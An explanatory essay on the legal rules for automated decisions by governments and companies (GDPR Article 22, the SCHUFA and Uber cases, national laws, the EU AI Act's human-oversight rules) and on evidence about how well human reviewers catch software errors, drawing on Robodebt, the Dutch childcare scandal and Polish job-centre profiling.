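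In an invented example, childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the state pays €10,000 and the parents should pay €2,000. The parents can prove payments of only €1,500, which brings the total paid to €11,500. A proportional calculation would entitle them to €9,583, so they should repay €417. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they would have had to repay the full €10,000. If the office decided that they had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, it could also refuse them a normal instalment plan.

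The Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the Dutch government, accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could reduce the benefit in proportion. Parents who appealed before then faced a human official and a human judge, and still lost the whole benefit over a small gap.

The government initially estimated that 26,000 parents were affected. Nearly 70,000 people later applied for compensation, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised about 40,000 as victims. The model did not select all of them. A team set up to combat organised fraud investigated childminding agencies and treated their clients as suspects. In the best-known case, it stopped the benefits of about 300 families who had used one agency.

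In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee found that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000 each, far more than most Australians got from the first Robodebt settlement.

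### Missing evidence and missing reasons

In most cases under Australia's Robodebt scheme, no official decided whether a particular person owed money. Dutch officials did make that decision, but they did not know why a file had been sent to them. A rule requiring a human to decide would have prohibited much of Robodebt but changed little in the Dutch procedure.

Robodebt needed evidence of fortnightly income, which the department could have obtained by asking employers, as it had done before. The Dutch office should have removed nationality from the model and told officials which features had raised a score. But an official who shared the model's assumptions might then have treated a low income as a reason to look harder. To reduce that risk, the office could have mixed randomly chosen files with the high-scoring ones and not told reviewers which were which. Reviewers would have had no score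 to make them suspicious, and managers could have compared the error rates to see whether the model found more mistakes than random selection.

Neither repair would have removed the political pressure behind the schemes. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Australian budget already included the expected savings. In the Netherlands, public anger in 2013 over benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang led politicians to demand tougher checks. Voters can legitimately want strict enforcement of benefit rules, and elected governments in both countries were responding to that demand. But the Dutch law, as officials and judges applied it, made a small mistake ruinous no matter how the office had found it. Under the proportional approach of 2019, the parents in the example would have owed €417 even if a discriminatory model had selected them.

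Voters could in principle have held the ministers responsible. Australians re-elected Morrison's government in May 2019, nine months after the outside solicitors had advised that averaging was unlawful. Voters did not know about the advice, and the government did not abandon averaging until six months after the election. Dutch voters had the parliamentary report three months before their election in March 2021, and Rutte's party still came first. An election decides many questions at once, and the families who had lost their childcare benefit were a small part of the electorate.

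## When the law requires a human decision

European law limited what software could decide alone long before the Australian and Dutch scandals. A French statute of 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing, and an EU directive of 1995 turned the idea into a general right, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The right is now in Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied to companies and public authorities since May 2018, and the leading case on that article concerns a loan.

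### A refusal that nobody claimed to have decided

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA assumes that a person will behave as others who share her characteristics did, and gives her a score that expresses the probability that she will repay.

OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted it to delete entries she considered wrong. According to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which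 asked the CJEU whether the score was itself a decision.

### What Article 22 prohibits and permits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR gives automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment without human intervention as examples of decisions that affect people in a similarly significant way. The CJEU reads the right as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects.

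Software may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. An authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these must include the same rights. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

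These safeguards mostly apply after the decision. People who do not know they can ask for a human will not ask, so the software's result stands. Other articles of the GDPR therefore require organisations to tell people that they use automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". OQ could demand that information from SCHUFA only if SCHUFA had made a decision.

### Why the judges treated the score as the decision

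On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that the credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The scores also had a significant effect on applicants, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

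The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Splitting one decision between two organisations would let both avoid Article 22.

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. The result therefore depends on how lenders use a score, and the same software can count as making the decision at one bank and only supporting it at another. If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score is the decision. If its staff look into each case and refuse 600, the score is probably only decision support. The judgment gives no percentage at which a score becomes a decision.

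By this reasoning, the signature software in Clark County, Nevada, did not decide against anyone in 2020, because election workers accepted about 98% of the signatures it passed to them. The CJEU did not need to find out whether the banks followed the scores out of carelessness or because the scores were good, since an applicant rejected because of a score needs an explanation of it either way.

SCHUFA could still produce credit scores after the ruling, but it now needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. It added that a national law authorising such scores must respect the GDPR's other principles and may not fix in advance how to balance the interests of the company and the individual.

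The reasoning also applies to public offices that act on scores. In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials made the final decisions, so the benefits office could have argued that Article 22 did not apply. But if a high score had almost always led the office to check a family and stop its payments, parents could have argued, after the SCHUFA judgment, that the score itself was the decision.

### An explanation that a person can use

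On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be.

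In an invented example, a company gives each applicant 100 points, deducts points for certain facts and refuses anyone below 60. A woman with 52 points could receive a list of 40 weights and still not know what went wrong. The company could help her more with one sentence explaining that it had deducted 15 points for two changes of address in a year and that she would otherwise have had 67. If she had moved only once, she would then know which record to correct. The Robodebt notices did not explain the amount of the debt, so they gave people no such starting point.

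Rijo explains that a company with real trade secrets must submit them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs them against the person's right to know. The company cannot simply refuse to answer. An Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

### The fine against Uber

The largest penalty for automated decisions so far is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, Uber's systems blocked drivers' accounts temporarily when they detected possible fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customers gave low ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions. Blocked drivers could not take rides and so earned nothing.

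Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta. The violations took place from 2018 to 2022. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says it will appeal. The company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the authority had examined policies Uber gave up years ago, and that drivers now get human reviews and can appeal.

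The case shows how slowly the law can work for the people it protects. A French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020. The fine came six years later, and because it goes to the state, drivers who want compensation for lost earnings must claim it separately. The fine may do more for future drivers, because a company that expects one has a reason to have a person review a fraud alert before blocking an account. Article 22 does not say how much that person has to do.

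### How much the human has to do

An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "confirm". Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require more than a token review, by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023. Uber had argued that its staff reviewed some decisions to dismiss drivers for fraud, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was more than symbolic.

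The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, without needing a contract, a law or consent to justify them, but they must inform the person, let her comment on the decision and contest it, and give her access to a human. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

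The British law's safeguards apply only to automated decisions, so it still has to separate these from human ones. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated predictions about a person. The law does not define "meaningful" further, but it lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. A minister could classify a quick confirmation as meaningful, and the people affected would lose the safeguards even though the software worked as before.

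California's privacy regulator wrote a more detailed definition in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. A business is exempt only if its reviewer knows how to "interpret and use the technology's output", analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

| Requirement for the reviewer | EU guidelines | UK statute | California rules |
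|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Ability to interpret the output | Yes, as "competence" | Not stated | Yes, expressly |
| Information beyond the output | Yes, all relevant data | Not stated | Yes, if relevant |
| A minimum amount of time | No | No | No |

The clerk in the hypothetical electoral office, who saw only the matching details, would fail both the European and the Californian test. The judicial officers in West Bengal would probably pass, despite having little more than two minutes per case, because they had legal training, each voter's documents and the power to overrule the software. Regulators may have avoided setting a minimum time because simple cases need less time than hard ones. They could instead require organisations to record how long reviews take and how often reviewers depart from the software's output.

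### The EU's plan to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the individual's right with a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

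That change alone may matter less than it seems, because "prohibited unless" and "allowed only where" permit the same decisions if the conditions stay the same. Still, courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so the wording could affect doubtful cases. People would also find it harder to recognise that they have a right if the law no longer states one.

The proposal would also make it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception. At present, a company whose employees could easily make a decision will struggle to show that it is "necessary" for software to make it alone. Under the Commission's text, the exception would apply whether or not a human could decide. A lender has to decide on every loan application before it can sign a contract, so it could automate all of these decisions. Uber could have argued that blocking suspected fraudsters was necessary for its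 contracts with drivers, but it would still have had to give them access to a human.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, first seemed inclined to leave Article 22 alone. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the restructuring. By June their position was more mixed. A draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) moved the individual's right back to the start of the article, but its explanatory notes kept the looser test. Under those notes, a company may use software alone even where a human could decide, but should choose the less intrusive method where several automated ones work equally well.

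The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Summaries by SCL, a technology law association, and White (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) cover AI training, pseudonymised data and cookies but do not mention Article 22, so the June draft is the best available guide to what the governments want on automated decisions. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and the German objections it describes concerned the cookie rules.

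The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and Rudl expects one in February 2027. A joint draft by its civil liberties and industry committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules. It also reports that the centre left wants to keep the present law and that far-right groups increasingly oppose the changes. National leaders had wanted the whole package finished by the end of 2026.

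The contract change would affect public offices less than companies. A benefit, a tax bill or an entry on the voter roll does not depend on a contract, so an authority that wants software to decide alone normally needs a law that authorises it. National legislators then decide how much automation to allow.

### What four countries let public authorities automate

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A vehicle tax based on engine size and emissions can qualify. When a rule says an office "may" waive a fee in cases of hardship, the decision cannot be fully automated, because the legislature expects someone to consider the particular case.

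Software would probably apply a hardship rule more evenly than hundreds of officials, but it would do so by fixing in advance which hardships count, and the legislature chose the word "may" because it could not list them. Consistency is a better reason for writing a more precise rule, which parliament can debate, than for leaving those details to a program that works out of public view.

Under German tax law, an official has to handle the matter if a taxpayer writes an explanation in a designated field of the return. The tax offices' risk software must also pass a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns to officials for a full check, which can reveal errors in returns that the software did not flag. The text field helps only people who use it, so it would not have helped someone who never opened the letter.

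France allows wider automation but restricts the type of software. In a decision of 12 June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld a law letting authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The authority must state on the decision that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. It may not use sensitive data or decide an appeal solely by algorithm. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the required notice has been void.

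The Council also held that the authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it was applied to her. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision. An authority might still train a model on old files, freeze it and approve each new version, as long as it can explain the results. The restriction would not have barred the self-learning Dutch risk model, because that model only selected files.

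Italy chose a general requirement of human responsibility. In 2019 its highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on complaints from teachers whom a program had assigned to distant posts without regard to their preferences. The judges required that people be able to understand such a program and that a human be able to check, confirm or reject its result. Law 132 of 2025 now lets public authorities use AI only to support their decisions. The official keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the outcome. The law does not specify how much time or information the official must have, so she could be responsible for a result she had no means of checking.

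Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, sorts federal government systems into four levels by the harm they can do. Effects are reversible and brief at level I, and irreversible and perpetual at level IV. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive also covers systems that only assess people for an official.

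The department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire that sets the level. Its answers about risk produce a percentage, and level III starts above 50%. If the department scores at least 80% of the available points for its precautions, the method deducts 15% from the result. This moves a system with a risk score of 55% down to level II, where its decisions no longer need a human. Good precautions deserve some credit, but this deduction can remove one of the most important ones, the human reviewer.

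These rules work differently when applied to the invented electoral office, whose software removes voters when three fields match a death record. The table assumes that each rule covers the office and that the office wants to remove the clerk from the process.

| Rule | Could the software remove the voter alone? |
|---|---|
| Germany | Only if a legal provision permitted it. Whether someone has died leaves no discretion, so legislators could allow it. |
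| France | Yes, since the matching rule is fixed. The notice must mention the algorithm, and the office may not leave an appeal to it. |
| Italy | Possibly. The AI law may not cover a simple matching rule. With a learning model, an official would have to decide. |
| Canada | Depends on the level. A lost vote is irreversible, but the event is over in a day. |

None of these rules would reliably prevent the woman's removal, because each covers who decides, not how strong the evidence must be. Germany's comes closest because legislators would have to approve the automation openly and might ask whether three matching fields prove a death.

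### A letter from a computer that was not a decision

In Europe, the SCHUFA judgment treats a computer's output as a decision so that people can challenge it. An Australian court reached nearly the opposite result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax official had entered details of Mr Pintarich's debt into a program, which produced a letter from a template. The letter offered to settle the debt, including interest, for about A$839,000 if he paid by the end of January 2015. He paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

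Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had not decided to waive the interest and had not seen the letter before it went out, so there was no decision to bind the tax office.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, reasoning that authorities increasingly make complex decisions without human mental processes and that the legal idea of a decision must change to reflect this. People need to be able to rely on a letter from an authority that looks like a decision, because they can hardly find out whether an official thought about the matter first.

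The majority was reasonably concerned that, without its test, a typing error or faulty template could commit the state to giving away large sums. But the test puts the risk of a faulty program on the recipient, who is less likely to notice the fault than the office that runs the program. Taken literally, the test could also leave someone who receives an automated refusal with no decision to appeal, because nobody reached a conclusion. The West Bengal voters whose cases no judicial officer completed are in that position.

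Parliament can avoid this problem by statute. Australia's social security law, for example, lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as that person's own. Such a clause makes someone answerable for the decisions, but they can still be unlawful, as Robodebt showed.

### Rights for individuals, not for electorates

Nearly all of these rules deal with one decision about one person, which suits some election cases. The CJEU held in 2022, in a Bulgarian dispute about filming vote counts, that the GDPR applies to the organisation of national elections. If software alone removed a voter from the roll in an EU country, she could therefore rely on Article 22. But the GDPR gives an organisation one month to respond to her request, and up to three in complex cases. In West Bengal, ten days passed between the opening of the tribunals and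 the first day of voting.

Article 22 gives little protection where software influences voters without deciding anything about them. Its test is the effect on each person rather than on the electorate. Rijo notes that the article does not apply to most online advertising, because showing someone an advertisement rarely affects that person significantly. The same would be true of one campaign video in a Romanian's feed, or one chatbot answer that overlooks a small party.

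Individual claims do not guarantee a fair election, even when each one is good. Suppose a constituency has 100,000 voters, evenly divided between candidates A and B. Software wrongly removes 1% of A's supporters (500 people) and 3% of B's (1,500 people) from the roll, and half of each group get back on in time. If everyone else votes, A wins by 500 votes. Each person still missing can complain about her own removal, but Article 22 gives none of them a claim about the result. B's other supporters, whose entries were correct, have no claim.

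The French association that complained about Uber combined the cases of 170 drivers, and a civic group could do the same for voters. The group would still have to name people whom the software had treated wrongly. Italy's 2025 law goes a little further, stating that the use of AI must not harm the democratic conduct of political life or expose public debate to unlawful interference. This is a principle for the state, and the law gives voters no procedure for enforcing it.

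Electoral law offers a better model. Any eligible voter in Germany may object to the validity of a Bundestag election. The two Germans who challenged the voting computers therefore did not have to show that a machine had changed their own votes, and the court could consider the danger the machines posed to the whole electorate. The weakness of that procedure is that a voter can object only once the election is over.

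## Human oversight under the EU AI Act and the evidence on human reviewers

Article 22 of the GDPR stops protecting people once a human takes a meaningful part in a decision. The EU's AI Act also covers systems that support human decisions. It requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, but this helps the public only if reviewers notice errors and act on them. Clerks at Polish job centres could reject the category that a scoring tool gave an unemployed person, but early statistics suggest that they did so in just under 1% of cases.

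### What a reviewer must be able to do

The Act divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it. If a benefits office buys a risk model from a software company, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that reviewers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

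1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions.
2. Stay aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

The provider can build oversight measures into the software, for example by showing the records behind a flag, or specify measures for the office to carry out. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the office must choose reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them. If the office has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

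The fourth ability gives the reviewer the final say, and Article 26 requires the office to give the reviewer the authority to use it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time for a review or protects a reviewer who often overrules the software. Article 26 leaves offices free to organise their own staff and resources. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but regulators or courts would have to interpret it that way. The clerk in the invented electoral office could have training, authority and a stop button, but only 72 seconds and no evidence of whether the woman was alive.

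Inspectors will also find compliance hard to measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when a reviewer understands a system's limits well enough. Awareness of automation bias is especially hard to test, because a reviewer can describe the bias correctly in training and still accept a wrong output at work.

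Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people by comparing their faces, for example, with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten and they work independently, both will confirm only about one in a hundred. If the second sees the first one's approval and defers to it, the rate could stay close to one in ten. EU or national lawmakers may waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

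### Which election and welfare software the Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers systems that help public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters do not encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

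The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk even if a case handler then assesses each one, because the flag alone can cause a delay or suspension. The Dutch childcare model worked this way. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes AI voting aids, campaign chatbots and software that targets political advertisements as high-risk, but not ballot-counting software or neutral chatbots that tell voters when and where to vote.

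The Commission plans to adopt final guidelines on these categories by the end of 2026. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the draft guidelines also exclude general recommendation algorithms, although they acknowledge that these can influence political opinions. It also argues that software for maintaining voter lists falls outside the election category because its purpose is administrative. The table applies these readings to software like that in the earlier cases, assuming that an organisation used it in the EU and that it counted as AI.

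| Software | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Risk model for childcare benefit | Yes |
| AI tool that recommends a party | Yes |
| General chatbot | Possibly, if it lacks safeguards against giving voting advice |
| TikTok's recommendation algorithm | No, according to the draft guidelines |
| Vote-counting software | No |
| Software that flags voters for removal from the roll | Probably not |

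The election category covers only systems intended to persuade. A program that wrongly removes a voter is not intended to persuade anyone, so its provider would not have to design it for human oversight, although the removal does more certain harm than a poor match in a voting aid. Signature-checking software would probably be exempt too, because point 1(a) excludes tools that only confirm that a person is who she claims to be. Legislators could close this gap by adding systems that help decide who may vote or whose ballot counts.

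### Why the rules do not apply yet

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 29 June the Council of the EU adopted an amendment that postponed them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers pointed out that the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Commission had wanted to start the rules only after confirming that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

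The rules will cover a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A benefits office that introduces a risk model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the model had to meet Article 14.

### How Poland sorted its unemployed

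In 2014 Poland's labour ministry gave job centres in almost 350 towns and cities a tool that sorted unemployed people into three categories. According to *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, the tool used 24 pieces of information about each person. Some came from registration, such as age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. Clerks collected the rest in an interview, where they had to match the person's answers to options in a list, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, reports that each item scored between 0 and 8 points. The final score determined the category.

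| Category | Share of unemployed people, according to the research institute HIIG | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I, close to finding work | 2% | Limited, such as training vouchers or money to start a business |
| II, needing support | 65% | The widest range of programmes |
| III, facing serious difficulties | 33% | Very little in practice |

The categories mattered because money was short. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on an employment programme. The ministry did not directly control the local job centres, but the tool let it influence whom they helped.

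The ministry presented the tool as advisory, and the screen let clerks accept or refuse the result. Clerks rarely refused it. AlgorithmWatch attributes this mostly to a lack of time, but clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The ministry wanted more standardised decisions, which gave clerks another reason to follow the software. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on such reviewers into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. On that analysis, training clerks would address only part of the problem.

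A refusal rate of 1% also means that clerks corrected at most 10 errors per 1,000 people. If the software had put 100 of those people in the wrong category, at least 90 of the errors would have remained.

However, clerks may have had more influence than the statistics suggest. AlgorithmWatch found that in many offices the computer in effect decided, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment, and some clerks adjusted decisions to what the unemployed person expected. Clerks also chose which listed answer to record, so they could influence the score before the software calculated it, and the data would not show a refusal.

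Few refusals could also mean that the tool was accurate, but this one had basic faults. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it used unreliable data and misapplied a statistical model for measuring personal traits. Its designers had also adjusted the formula to fit their assumptions instead of the results of their analysis.

The law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the tool had categorized them or to demand that a person reconsider the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, also conclude that profiling deprived people of a right of appeal. Many nevertheless complained under general administrative law.

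Other institutions ended Poland's profiling scheme. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, used freedom-of-information law and a court case to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules, then published them. This helped people understand the tool, and some used the information to get a better result. The Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third category. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called the tool useless for their daily work.

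The human rights commissioner challenged the law in the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018, after job centres had used the tool for about four years, the Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The ruling was not based on whether clerks had a real chance to disagree with the tool. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

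### Do people follow software more than other advice?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. One group was told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and another that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm's prediction no more than the expert's.

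The second experiment, with 904 people, again found no automation bias. But participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes, whether the prediction came from software or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find this pattern. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also differ from the public in other ways.

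The experiments compared advice from software with advice from people, so a clerk who accepted both too readily would not count as biased towards the machine. The results therefore do not show that officials check software carefully. They do suggest that a second human opinion will not correct excessive trust in software, because people may trust that opinion just as much.

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated by gender, and another was designed to be fair. Participants followed both equally often, so their review did not remove the discrimination. The fair version led to less biased choices, although participants' own preferences still affected the outcome. A reviewer who sees one application at a time can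 hardly detect discrimination, because it shows up in the pattern across many applications.

Interviews give a more favourable picture of officials. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked frontline staff how they used algorithmic tools. Most combined the output with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. However, people may not notice that they defer, or may not want to admit it to an interviewer. The Polish statistics recorded what clerks did, but not any changes they made to the answers beforehand.

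Deference may also grow with practice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments on assistance that gives people direct answers. People relied on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The essay gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the effect holds in public offices, a trial lasting a few weeks would overstate how vigilant reviewers will be after a year.

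### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer can make mistakes in both directions. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of these errors but also overturns 45 decisions that were right. The number of errors then rises:

**100 − 30 + 45 = 115**

This reviewer changed 75 decisions, and 40% of the changes were improvements. He caught 30% of the software's errors and wrongly overturned only 5% of its correct decisions, but the software made nine times as many correct decisions as errors. The next table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the software's accuracy.

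| Software errors in 1,000 cases | Corrected | Newly introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |

If *e* is the software's error rate, *h* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct decisions that he overturns, review reduces the number of errors only if:

**h × e > f × (1 − e)**

For the reviewer in the example, this holds when the software gets more than about 14% of cases wrong. As the software improves, the reviewer has to become more careful about overturning it just to avoid doing harm.

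Older experiments found a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The shortfall was largest in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to improve on the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The AI systems in those experiments were far weaker than current ones, so the averages are out of date, but this last finding suggests that human review will improve accuracy less often as software gets better.

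Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but they seldom are. Suppose the 30 corrections granted benefits to people the software had wrongly refused, and the 45 new errors were payments to people who did not qualify. The review would still be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as harmful as a wrongful payment. An office can also restrict which decisions reviewers may change, as Nevada does with signatures.

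### Does an oversight rule make bad software acceptable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies, makes the best-known case against relying on human reviewers. Green argues that these policies let governments use controversial software as long as a person supervises it, although research suggests that people cannot reliably provide that supervision. He says this reassures the public without making it safer, and that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a frontline clerk and not on the officials who bought the software or the company that made it.

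Green therefore wants institutions to do more of the overseeing. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using software for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. It could no longer assume that review works until someone proves otherwise. The public and its representatives would then examine and approve the agency's plan.

The Polish case partly supports his argument. The data protection authority objected to profiling before it began, but the ministry went ahead with a tool that it called advisory. The ministry might have done so without that label, so the case does not show that the clerks' formal power made the scheme possible. But the clerks made few corrections, and it was auditors, campaigners and a court that ended the scheme.

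The Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* takes the criticism further, claiming there is no evidence that oversight works. The earlier cases contradict this. Election workers in Clark County and judicial officers in West Bengal cleared most of the voters whose cases reached them. In both places, reviewers had material the software had not used, such as further signatures or the voter's documents. By law, they were also expected to reach their own conclusions.

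Green's proposal would not help everyone either. Approval in advance might have kept the Polish tool out of job centres, but even sound systems make mistakes, and someone with a wrong result needs a person who can change it. The Act's requirements could meet that need alongside the approval Green describes. His objection is strongest when a government uses the reviewer to justify skipping that approval.

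### What a reviewer needs

Reviewing 1,000 cases at 72 seconds each takes 20 hours. In the same time, a reviewer could spend six minutes on each of 200 cases. An office could pick cases where an error would do the most harm or where the software is least certain, and include some chosen at random, as German tax offices do. The other 800 decisions would have no human reviewer, so the office would need a law that permits this, but it would at least be open about which decisions a person had examined.

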